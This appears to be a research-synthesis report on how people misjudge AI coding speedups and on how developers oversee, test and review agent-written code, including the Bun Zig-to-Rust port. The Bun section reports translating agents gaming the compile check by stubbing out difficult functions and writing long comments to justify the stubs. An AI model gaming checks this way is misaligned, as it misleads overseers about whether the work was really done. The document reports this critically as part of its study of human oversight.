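An honest estimate of speedup can still exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. The researcher did that task ten times as fast but would never have spent ten hours on it, so AI saved far less than nine hours. To avoid this problem, METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that these are also too high. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could look at published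 work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gain.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also be less useful for their work. Nobody measured the respondents' actual gains, so the survey can't show which group's answers were most accurate.

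In another analysis, METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January 2026. It estimated that they did the tasks they gave the agent about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR calls this a soft upper bound, since people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do quickly.

The largest claims come from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal polls that METR saw while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered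 the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

The assessment also found that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This figure can't be used to check the 12 that employees reported, because the index tracks how quickly the models improve, while the poll was about how much work each person gets done. The two numbers could be very different even if the poll were perfectly accurate.

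### Predicted and actual seconds

In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had both asked people about their speed and measured it on the same tasks, its own 2025 trial. The closest later work, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used much smaller tasks. Its three studies included 2,691 people in total and used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56.

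In the second study, some participants predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Others were randomly assigned to do the tasks either with the chatbot or alone.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Effort without AI (out of 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (out of 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

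Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than alone. They expected help from another participant to save only about 11 seconds.

People knew roughly how long they would take alone but underestimated how long they would take with AI. They knew how little effort the chatbot would require but overestimated the effort of doing the task themselves. Both mistakes make AI look more helpful than it is.

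Experience did not correct the estimates. In the third study, people were randomly assigned to do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, and then everyone could choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less inclined to agree that these tasks would be faster to do alone. This makes sense if people learn only from the method they use, since someone who has just spent 70 seconds getting a sum from a chatbot hasn't found out that doing it alone takes less time.

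These were predictions about trivial tasks by people who didn't do them, so they don't show how well someone remembers an afternoon of supervising an agent. But the study and METR's trial found errors in the same direction, with different people, tools and tasks.

### Why people might misjudge their speed

Nobody has established why perceived and actual speed differ. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, published by IBM, that METR's work "does not fully speak to" the cause.

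One proposed explanation is that waiting feels shorter than working. The researchers labelled screen recordings and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. A developer who reads the news while the AI generates code may not think of that time as part of the task.

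Waiting can't explain much of the gap, though. It took only 4% of the developers' time, or about five minutes of a 119-minute task. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took another 9%, or about 11 minutes. If developers had forgotten both, they would still have remembered about 104 minutes, but they believed the task took 80. Forgetting time spent prompting or idle could account for some of the rest.

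Yu and colleagues' results suggest that people do overlook the time prompting takes. Participants predicted that a task would take 43.3 seconds with AI, but those who did the tasks needed 48.7 seconds just to write the prompt and another 37.6 to deal with the answer. Many of the prompts (41%) were direct copies of the task instructions.

Another proposed explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. In the same experiment, AI reduced reported effort by about a quarter but completion time by only 8%, so anyone who judged time by effort would overestimate the time saved. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been right to, since two easier hours can be preferable to a hard hour and 40 minutes. However, neither study shows that feeling less effort caused the misjudgment.

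People may also count the time AI saves them in producing something but not the time they spend checking and repairing it. According to Slashdot, Foxit, a document software company, surveyed 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the US and UK. The executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes verifying its output. The desk workers reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on verification. If these estimates are right and the savings don't already account for checking, executives gain 16 minutes a week and desk workers lose 14. But some respondents may have already subtracted the checking time, in which case this calculation subtracts it twice. All the figures are self-reported, and the survey comes from a vendor.

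In an Epoch AI survey of workers, people who edited AI output heavily did not consistently report smaller time savings than people who used it almost unchanged. The heavy editors may not have counted the time they spent editing. They may also edit most on large tasks, where AI saves more time to begin with.

### More code, but few more releases

The amount of finished-looking work can also mislead people about how fast they worked. In METR's 2025 trial, when AI was allowed, developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, even though the tasks took longer. Seeing the extra code could easily have made them think they had worked faster.

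Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar difference in a much larger study. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

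| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The paper attributes the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as deciding what to build and reviewing changes. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that extra code only slightly makes up for missing human effort.

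A simplified version shows how strict this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort, and give them equal weight (an assumption for illustration). With an elasticity of 0.25, the finished output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises *Y* by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

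In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer reports hearing that developers now do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". That may be true of writing the code, but it would be a mistake to assume that the whole project is going that much faster. Demirer and colleagues didn't ask developers what they believed, so their data show how someone could be misled, but not whether anyone was.

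Releases are an imperfect measure as well. One release may now contain more than it used to, and the study covers little of the software that companies write for internal use. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching people on their earlier activity and by testing whether tools without AI had the same apparent effect. Across four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release.

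Company data are consistent with this. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied hundreds of software firms, according to Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu*, a Czech news report. After firms introduced agents, the amount of code rose by about 30%, but the number of finished tasks did not change significantly. Reviews of submitted changes took 49% longer on average, so some of the time programmers saved became work for their reviewers. Programmers who judge AI only by their own workday would not notice this extra review time.

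### How good people think their assisted work is

People can misjudge the quality of assisted work in much the same way. Fernandes and colleagues gave people problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and let them use a language model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that participants scored about three points higher than a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

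People overestimate themselves without AI too, so AI doesn't account for all four points. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, the people who perform worst overestimate themselves most. With AI, that pattern weakened or disappeared, and people who were good at the problems were no longer much more realistic about their scores than everyone else.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that good-looking work can mislead the person who produced it as well as its readers. People judge their ability partly by what they produce, and a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, although part of the skill is the system's. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were similarly confident about code with defects they had missed.

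The participants used a chat assistant to solve LSAT problems, which had right answers they could have worked out themselves. Someone who delegates a whole report to an agent has contributed less to it and may find it even harder to judge its quality. They may also feel less need to claim the report as their own success, which could make them more critical of it.

Some of the inflated confidence may persist after the help ends. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, some with AI assistance and some without, and then everyone played unaided. Those who had used AI rated their success in the unaided round higher than the others did, but they averaged only 0.25 more discs per game, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.58 to 1.09). Among the people who had assistance, those who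 did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), perhaps because they had left more of the thinking to the AI.

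## How people check an agent's work in practice

People who overrate AI-assisted work have less reason to check it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how they check the code an agent returns and the actions it asks permission to take.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey ran for five weeks in August and September 2026 and asked about the previous month's work. The questions covered how much freedom developers gave agents, how they reviewed code, how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and how demanding they found supervision. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203, rejecting most of the others because people had finished suspiciously fast. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, about half used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

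About half of the respondents (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 65 of the 97 less careful code reviewers (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 61% is less worrying than it sounds because it includes anyone who often approves just one of the seven types of action without looking closely. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can also be reasonable.

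Still, approving an action differs from checking a product. Suppose the agent working on the booking site asks to run a command that clears old test reservations. The owner has to predict what the command will do, probably while busy with something else. If the command runs on the live database, it will delete real customers' bookings, and the finished code may still be perfect. The owner can reread the code, run it, show it to a colleague or discard it, but discarding it won't restore the bookings. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit agent actions, so many might struggle to find out later what happened.

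Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these people may watch the agent work instead, but the survey can't confirm that.

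### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

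Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt agents more often because they stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the extra interruptions may only replace refusals, because a new user can stop a bad command by refusing permission, while someone with automatic approval has to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

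These logs are hard to compare with the survey. Someone who has turned on automatic approval sees no requests, so they could truthfully say that they never approve one without close review. Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the agent and intervene when needed. That is compatible with interruptions in only 5% to 9% of turns if most turns need no correction, but respondents may not be watching closely. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in summer 2025 rarely monitored agents live, and those who did mostly skimmed the agents' logs.

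### Seven ways to check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the result | Crashes and wrong results in the cases tried | Faults in other cases, and hidden side effects |
| Relying on tests | Faults that somebody wrote a test for | Misreadings that the tests share |
| Reading the diff | Suspicious lines and changes nobody requested | Missing code, and conflicts with code outside the diff |
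| Spot-checking | Faults that occur in many places | Rare faults |
| Comparing with one's own expectation | Implausible results | Plausible errors, and errors the user would also make |
| Asking the agent | Skipped steps and assumptions that it reports | Anything it misunderstood or misreports |
| Asking a second model | Many faults visible in the code | Faults that depend on knowledge of the project or the user's intentions |

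Spot-checking is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If half of an agent's 100 edits are wrong, five random checks have about a 97% chance of including a bad one. If only one edit is wrong, ten random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. The interviewed developers didn't choose at random, though. One looked for important files that were missing, and another read the names and inputs of every new function and asked whether the program needed it. Such checks are more efficient if the developer knows where faults are likely, but they will keep missing faults elsewhere.

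Reading a diff once may not be enough either. One developer said they have to review the code again after each correction because the agent may have changed something else. In the survey, 55% of respondents found large changes difficult to review, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

Asking the agent to explain itself takes little effort, but one interviewee estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and still sounded very confident. The explanation is most useful when it gives the user something to check separately. For example, if the agent says it never tested refunds, the user can test a refund.

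### Tests by the same agent

Several of the interviewed developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That developer also said people must take full responsibility for the tests, which is the difficult part when an agent writes them.

An agent that misread the request can repeat the misreading in its tests. Writing the code first can make this worse because, as *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) points out, the agent then reads its own faulty code before writing the tests.

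*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a faulty Java function for comparing two pieces of text. Its equality check can return false for identical text if the two pieces are stored in different kinds of object. A model read the code, treated this behaviour as intended, and wrote a test that required it.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing buggy code, and only 2.98% of those tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the repaired one. Some of this is expected, since most tests of a program have nothing to do with any particular bug. But models also wrote many more tests that passed only on the buggy version when they had seen the buggy code than when they had seen the repaired code. A developer who later fixes the bug will see such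 a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

People can make tests more independent by deciding the expected results from the original request, before anyone sees the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models caught more faults when they took the expected results from a written description, but the tests were still unreliable and people had to check them. The agent's own tests can still reveal crashes or show that a later change broke something, but they provide little evidence of whether the agent understood the request.

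### A second model's opinion

Only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they use another AI tool to review agent-written code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many bugs such tools find. They had agents review 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects without telling them that each change contained a bug, which people had already confirmed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review.

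For half of the changes, a human reviewer had found the bug before the project accepted the change. The agent found 79.6% of these bugs. For the other half, people discovered the bug only later, and the agent found 64.2% of them. The second result is encouraging because those bugs had got past whatever human review there was.

The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the agent together catch 82.1%. The first figure is 50% only because the researchers built half of the set from bugs that people had caught. The second is that half plus 64.2% of the other half, so it doesn't show how many bugs a person would find when working with the agent.

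Agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. Their performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one company's private code, where 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The models may also have seen the open-source code, but not the private code, during training.

These results look much better than Cuadron and Gupta's, whose agents barely beat guessing when they judged whether finished code was correct, but the tasks were different. The Opus 5 agent listed about six possible problems per change, and a list can include the real bug even if the agent can't tell correct code from faulty code. The detection rates don't count false alarms, so they don't show how many of the other comments would waste a developer's time.

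One interviewed developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This check is less reliable if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of tasks independently, both are wrong on only 1%. But if both misread ambiguous instructions in the same way, they could be wrong on the same 10%, and their agreement would not make either answer more likely to be correct.

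### Who reviews agent-written changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. This has more to do with the projects than with the agents, since in projects with both kinds of pull request, the human-written ones went without review slightly more often.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
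|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of their comments on agent-written work were instructions to an AI tool, such as requests to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written work. Many of the other comments may have been as brief as "thanks", so these numbers don't measure how closely anyone checked the work. GitHub also doesn't record whether the person who delegated the work read it before submitting it.

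*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more human review in the projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

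Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they reported using a largely similar range of checks on both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agent-written pull requests faster on average, perhaps because the changes were simpler.

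### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited access to commercial AI coding tools.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
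|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month, though AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers estimate that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, though some of their other methods give smaller estimates.

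The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large).

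The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have become more willing to abandon attempts that took little effort.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden surge of changes so bad that people noticed and removed them, but much weaker evidence that quality held up. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change, and people were looking at less of the code. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, and some faults take months to appear. Even with a steady revert rate, three times as many changes would mean three times as many reverts.

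He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix more bugs after submitting AI-written work. In the week after such a change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project, but also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. But the researchers couldn't tell which fix belonged to which change.

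### When a check pays

The company could not have kept checking every change as before without far more reviewers, and it may not have needed to. A check is worth doing if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check, including time wasted on false alarms. With a 10% chance of error, a 40% chance of catching it and a $500 loss, a check is worth up to 0.10 × 0.40 × $500 = $20. For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, that is 20 minutes.

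People have to guess the first two terms, and they can easily guess wrong.

| | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Apparent value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10% | 40% | $20 |
| Thinks errors are rare | 2% | 40% | $4 |
| Thinks the check is thorough | 10% | 90% | $45 |
| Makes both mistakes | 2% | 90% | $9 |

Suppose the check costs $15. People who think errors are rare will skip it and lose $5 on average. People who overrate the check will rightly do it, but they would also pay $40 for it and lose $20. After the work passes, they will also think the chance of a remaining error is about 1%, when it is really about 6%. Similarly, many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran generic checks and felt confident about code with a silent defect.

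A second check is worth less than the first. Once the work has passed one check, a second that also catches 40% of the remaining errors is worth about $12.50. The second check is worth nothing if it can only catch errors the first would have caught, as may happen when an agent reviews its own tests.

The rule also explains some approvals that look careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 would do harm, and a close look would catch half of the harmful ones. If the harm is $10 of lost work, a close look is worth half a cent, which is too little to bother. If the harm is $50,000 of deleted records, it is worth $25. It makes sense for developers to look closely at requests that could do serious damage, even though 999 in 1,000 are harmless.

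## Code that its owners no longer understand

Skipping a check can be sensible for one change but cause trouble after a hundred. Each time the owner of the booking site accepts code without reading it, the site gains code that the owner doesn't understand. Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to maintain it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) traces the term to a 2025 blog post by Jason Gorman. Gorman argued that teams build up this debt when they produce code faster than they can understand it, and that it causes problems later when they have to debug or change the code.

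### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Programmers already used "technical debt" to mean shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Suppose the agent wrote the booking site's refund calculation in three places. Anyone who changes the refund rule has to find all three, but a careful reader or a tool that looks for duplicates can find them. Comprehension debt is harder to find because it concerns what people know about the code, which can be tidy and pass every test even when nobody can explain how it works.

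*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking other parts of their product. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". She also describes "intent debt", which builds up when nobody writes down a system's goals and the reasons behind it.

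| Kind of debt | Example on the booking site | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The refund calculation appears in three places | Merge the three copies |
| Cognitive | Nobody on the team knows how the site decides who gets a refund | Study the code and explain it to the others |
| Intent | The 24-hour limit exists because the cleaners need a day's notice, but nobody recorded this | Ask whoever chose the limit, if they are still around |

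In Storey's sense of cognitive debt, it isn't a problem if one developer doesn't know the refund code, as long as a colleague does and people know whom to ask. She notes that other researchers use the term to mean that a person is less mentally engaged while working with AI. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) treats cognitive debt and comprehension debt as the same thing, which it defines as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human genuinely understands.

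Osmani's definition of the debt includes every line that nobody understands, while the one used above includes only those that somebody needs to understand. An agent that can do more of the maintenance reduces what people need to know, so under the definition used above it may reduce the debt even if nobody understands the code any better.

### What 207 students wrote in their diaries

Ahmad studied a software engineering course at Karlstad University in Sweden. Undergraduates in teams of four to six spent eight weeks building an app whose required features included a login, a step counter, a mood tracker and a leaderboard. They could use AI however they liked, and most reported using ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, so they were mainly working with chat assistants rather than agents. During the project, 207 students wrote 621 diary entries. Ahmad looked for recurring patterns in what they wrote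 about AI and found four ways comprehension debt built up.

The most direct of these is what Ahmad calls black-box acceptance, in which students used code without understanding why it worked. Some pasted a whole screen-layout file into ChatGPT, described the arrangement they wanted, and used the file it returned. This was quick, but the next change could be difficult. One student who wanted to change some code had trouble understanding even the "simplest syntax of language".

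Debt also built up through context mismatch, when the AI didn't have access to the rest of the project and wrote code that didn't fit it. One student had to keep correcting ChatGPT's database queries because they didn't fully account for how the database was built. Ahmad counts this as a source of debt because students often lacked the understanding they needed to adapt the code. But having to adapt it may also have taught them something, since another student wrote that it would be hard to integrate ChatGPT's code without understanding it. A coding agent can read the project and fit the code in by itself, which saves that work but removes a reason to learn how the project is put together.

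Ahmad describes "dependency-induced atrophy", in which students who kept relying on AI put less effort into reading documentation and working through errors themselves. A student who was new to React Native, a toolkit for building phone apps, found ChatGPT helpful at first but wrote that it had "become a crutch". "Atrophy" may be too strong, since this student was still learning the toolkit and eight weeks is a short time for a skill to decline.

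Finally, in verification bypass, the gaps in knowledge that led students to ask the AI for help also kept them from spotting its mistakes. Ahmad reports that students put code that seemed to work into their projects without checking it, and it failed later when it ran. The diary entry quoted as an example doesn't illustrate this well, because that student noticed that ChatGPT's long solution wasn't useful and solved the problem with teammates.

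Other students reduced the debt by asking AI to explain code or concepts. One rewrote the AI's code and "made sure I understood it before I used it". Making sure they understood the code probably mattered more than rewriting it, because the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who retyped an assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

These patterns are plausible, but diaries record only the gaps in understanding that people notice. A student who wrongly believes that they understand the login code wouldn't report a gap, and such cases may be the most serious. Ahmad didn't test what students understood or check their accounts against the projects' records, and the paper doesn't say how many students fitted each pattern. People in group projects don't always understand their teammates' code even without AI. Every team was free to use AI, so we can't tell how well the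 students would have understood their projects without it.

Ahmad concludes that AI amplifies students' existing inclination towards either speed or learning. That could be true, but the study didn't measure those inclinations before the students started using AI.

### Handing the repairs back to the agent

Professionals describe similar problems with much larger amounts of code. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 others. All of them build agents for software engineering, and 18 of the interviewees also use such agents in their daily work. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people "have started to give up" reading them.

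Technical debt can add to comprehension debt. Some interviewees said the code was also hard to read, because agents added conditions to functions that were already too long, or left an old version of a feature next to the new one, so readers had to understand both.

These developers often knew what they were putting off. One compared the AI's code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt they had to keep going. Another said that when you later want to reorganise code you accepted because it worked, "you have no way to begin."

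When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, some developers ask an agent to diagnose and fix it, then run regression tests to check that existing features still work. About 54% of the survey's respondents considered this effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices in the paper. Lyu and colleagues write that this practice works around comprehension debt without reducing it.

That seems right. If the agent corrects the clock error on the booking site, cancellations will work, but the owner will know no more about the code than before, and the code will have changed again. If agents can make every later repair too, the owner may never need to understand it. But the owner will need to if an agent can't find a fault, if the tests miss a bad repair, or if someone has to make a decision that the code can't settle, such as whether to drop the 24-hour limit. Cuadron and Gupta found that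 agents sometimes fail at repairs.

One interviewee proposed going further and treating the code as disposable. The team would keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and have an AI regenerate the software when necessary. About 67% of respondents rated this idea as effective. People would not have to understand the code, but they would need to understand the specifications and tests well enough to notice what was missing. If neither covered the confirmation e-mail, every new version of the booking site could leave it out.

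### What developers say in public

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. Some writers described developers who couldn't explain code they had merged, or who avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted. One wrote that a problem that takes ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system can take four hours when nobody does.

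The writers also suggested remedies, such as rejecting any change that its author can't explain or having an agent quiz the developer before accepting the code. One writer never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. Another suggests a quarterly audit in which the team picks files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. These ideas are sensible, but the review presents them as proposals and calls for research on whether they work.

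The review is good evidence of what worries developers but poor evidence of how common the problem is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were less likely to find teams that had delegated their code for a year without trouble. Many of the accounts also responded to a February 2026 blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, so the 76 accounts aren't independent observations. The researchers deliberately don't report how often each complaint appears.

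### Half a million lines in 11 days

The largest example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to convert it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose rules prevent many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. In May 2026, Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated it. The new version passed all of Bun's tests, and he merged it after 11 days. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

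Nobody could have read all of this as it was written. At an assumed 500 lines an hour (the real rate depends on the code and the reader), one person would need 1,071 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to review 535,496 lines. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 50 weeks. Even at 5,000 lines an hour, which is more than a line a second, reviewing the 535,496 lines would take 107 hours, more than the 88 hours in 11 eight-hour days.

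Sumner relied mainly on tests and other agents. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they work the same way whether Bun is in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, they make about 1.39 million checks. The tests predate the port, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, so the translating agents could not have built their own misreadings into them. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work, seeing only the diff and looking for reasons it was wrong.

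He also watched the process and changed the agents' instructions when they went wrong. At one point, the agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with stubs, and they wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. So he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

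The port still introduced 19 known regressions (features that used to work and then didn't), all of which the team has since fixed. One came from an assertion that also added a file to a list Bun uses to update web pages while a developer edits them. The Zig assertion ran in every version, but its Rust replacement ran only in the version built for debugging, so the version that users receive never added the file. The two lines look almost identical, so someone who didn't know how the languages differ could easily have missed the fault when reading them side by side.

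Bun shows how much code one engineer can now take responsibility for, but it isn't a clear case of comprehension debt. The agents translated the Zig code into Rust almost line by line, so Sumner and his team found the two versions very similar. Anyone who knew how a Zig function worked could largely follow its translation. Half a million lines of new features would be harder to understand, because nobody would already know an earlier version.

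Sumner's account is also the only evidence of how well the team understands the result, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The new code is in use, since the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. But Sumner published his account less than two months after merging the port, which is too early to know how easy the new code will be to maintain.

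### Reasons not to worry

Developers have always worked on code that they didn't write or fully understand. They inherit old systems, use libraries they have never read, and copy solutions from the web. Storey accepts this and adds that no single person has ever needed to understand a whole system. But she argues that the gap between the code and developers' understanding of it can now grow faster and is harder to detect.

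Code inherited from a colleague may also differ from an agent's code because a person once decided how it should work, and the team can often ask that person about it. A developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that some knowledge about a project isn't in the code and passes by word of mouth. If an agent chose the server's clock without mentioning it, no person made that decision, so nobody remembers the reason. But a colleague may have left or forgotten, while a saved conversation with an agent may still record what the user asked for and what the agent did.

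People can also ask an agent to explain the code when they need to. Willison passes on a tip to ask for two versions of a plan, a detailed one for the AI and an entertaining essay for the person. If a good explanation takes five minutes, learning the code in advance may be wasteful. Agents are better at explaining how the code behaves than why someone wanted it that way. An agent can find the 24-hour limit, but it can't connect that limit to the cleaners unless somebody recorded the reason. One writer reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues warned that AI may invent a confident-sounding reason instead.

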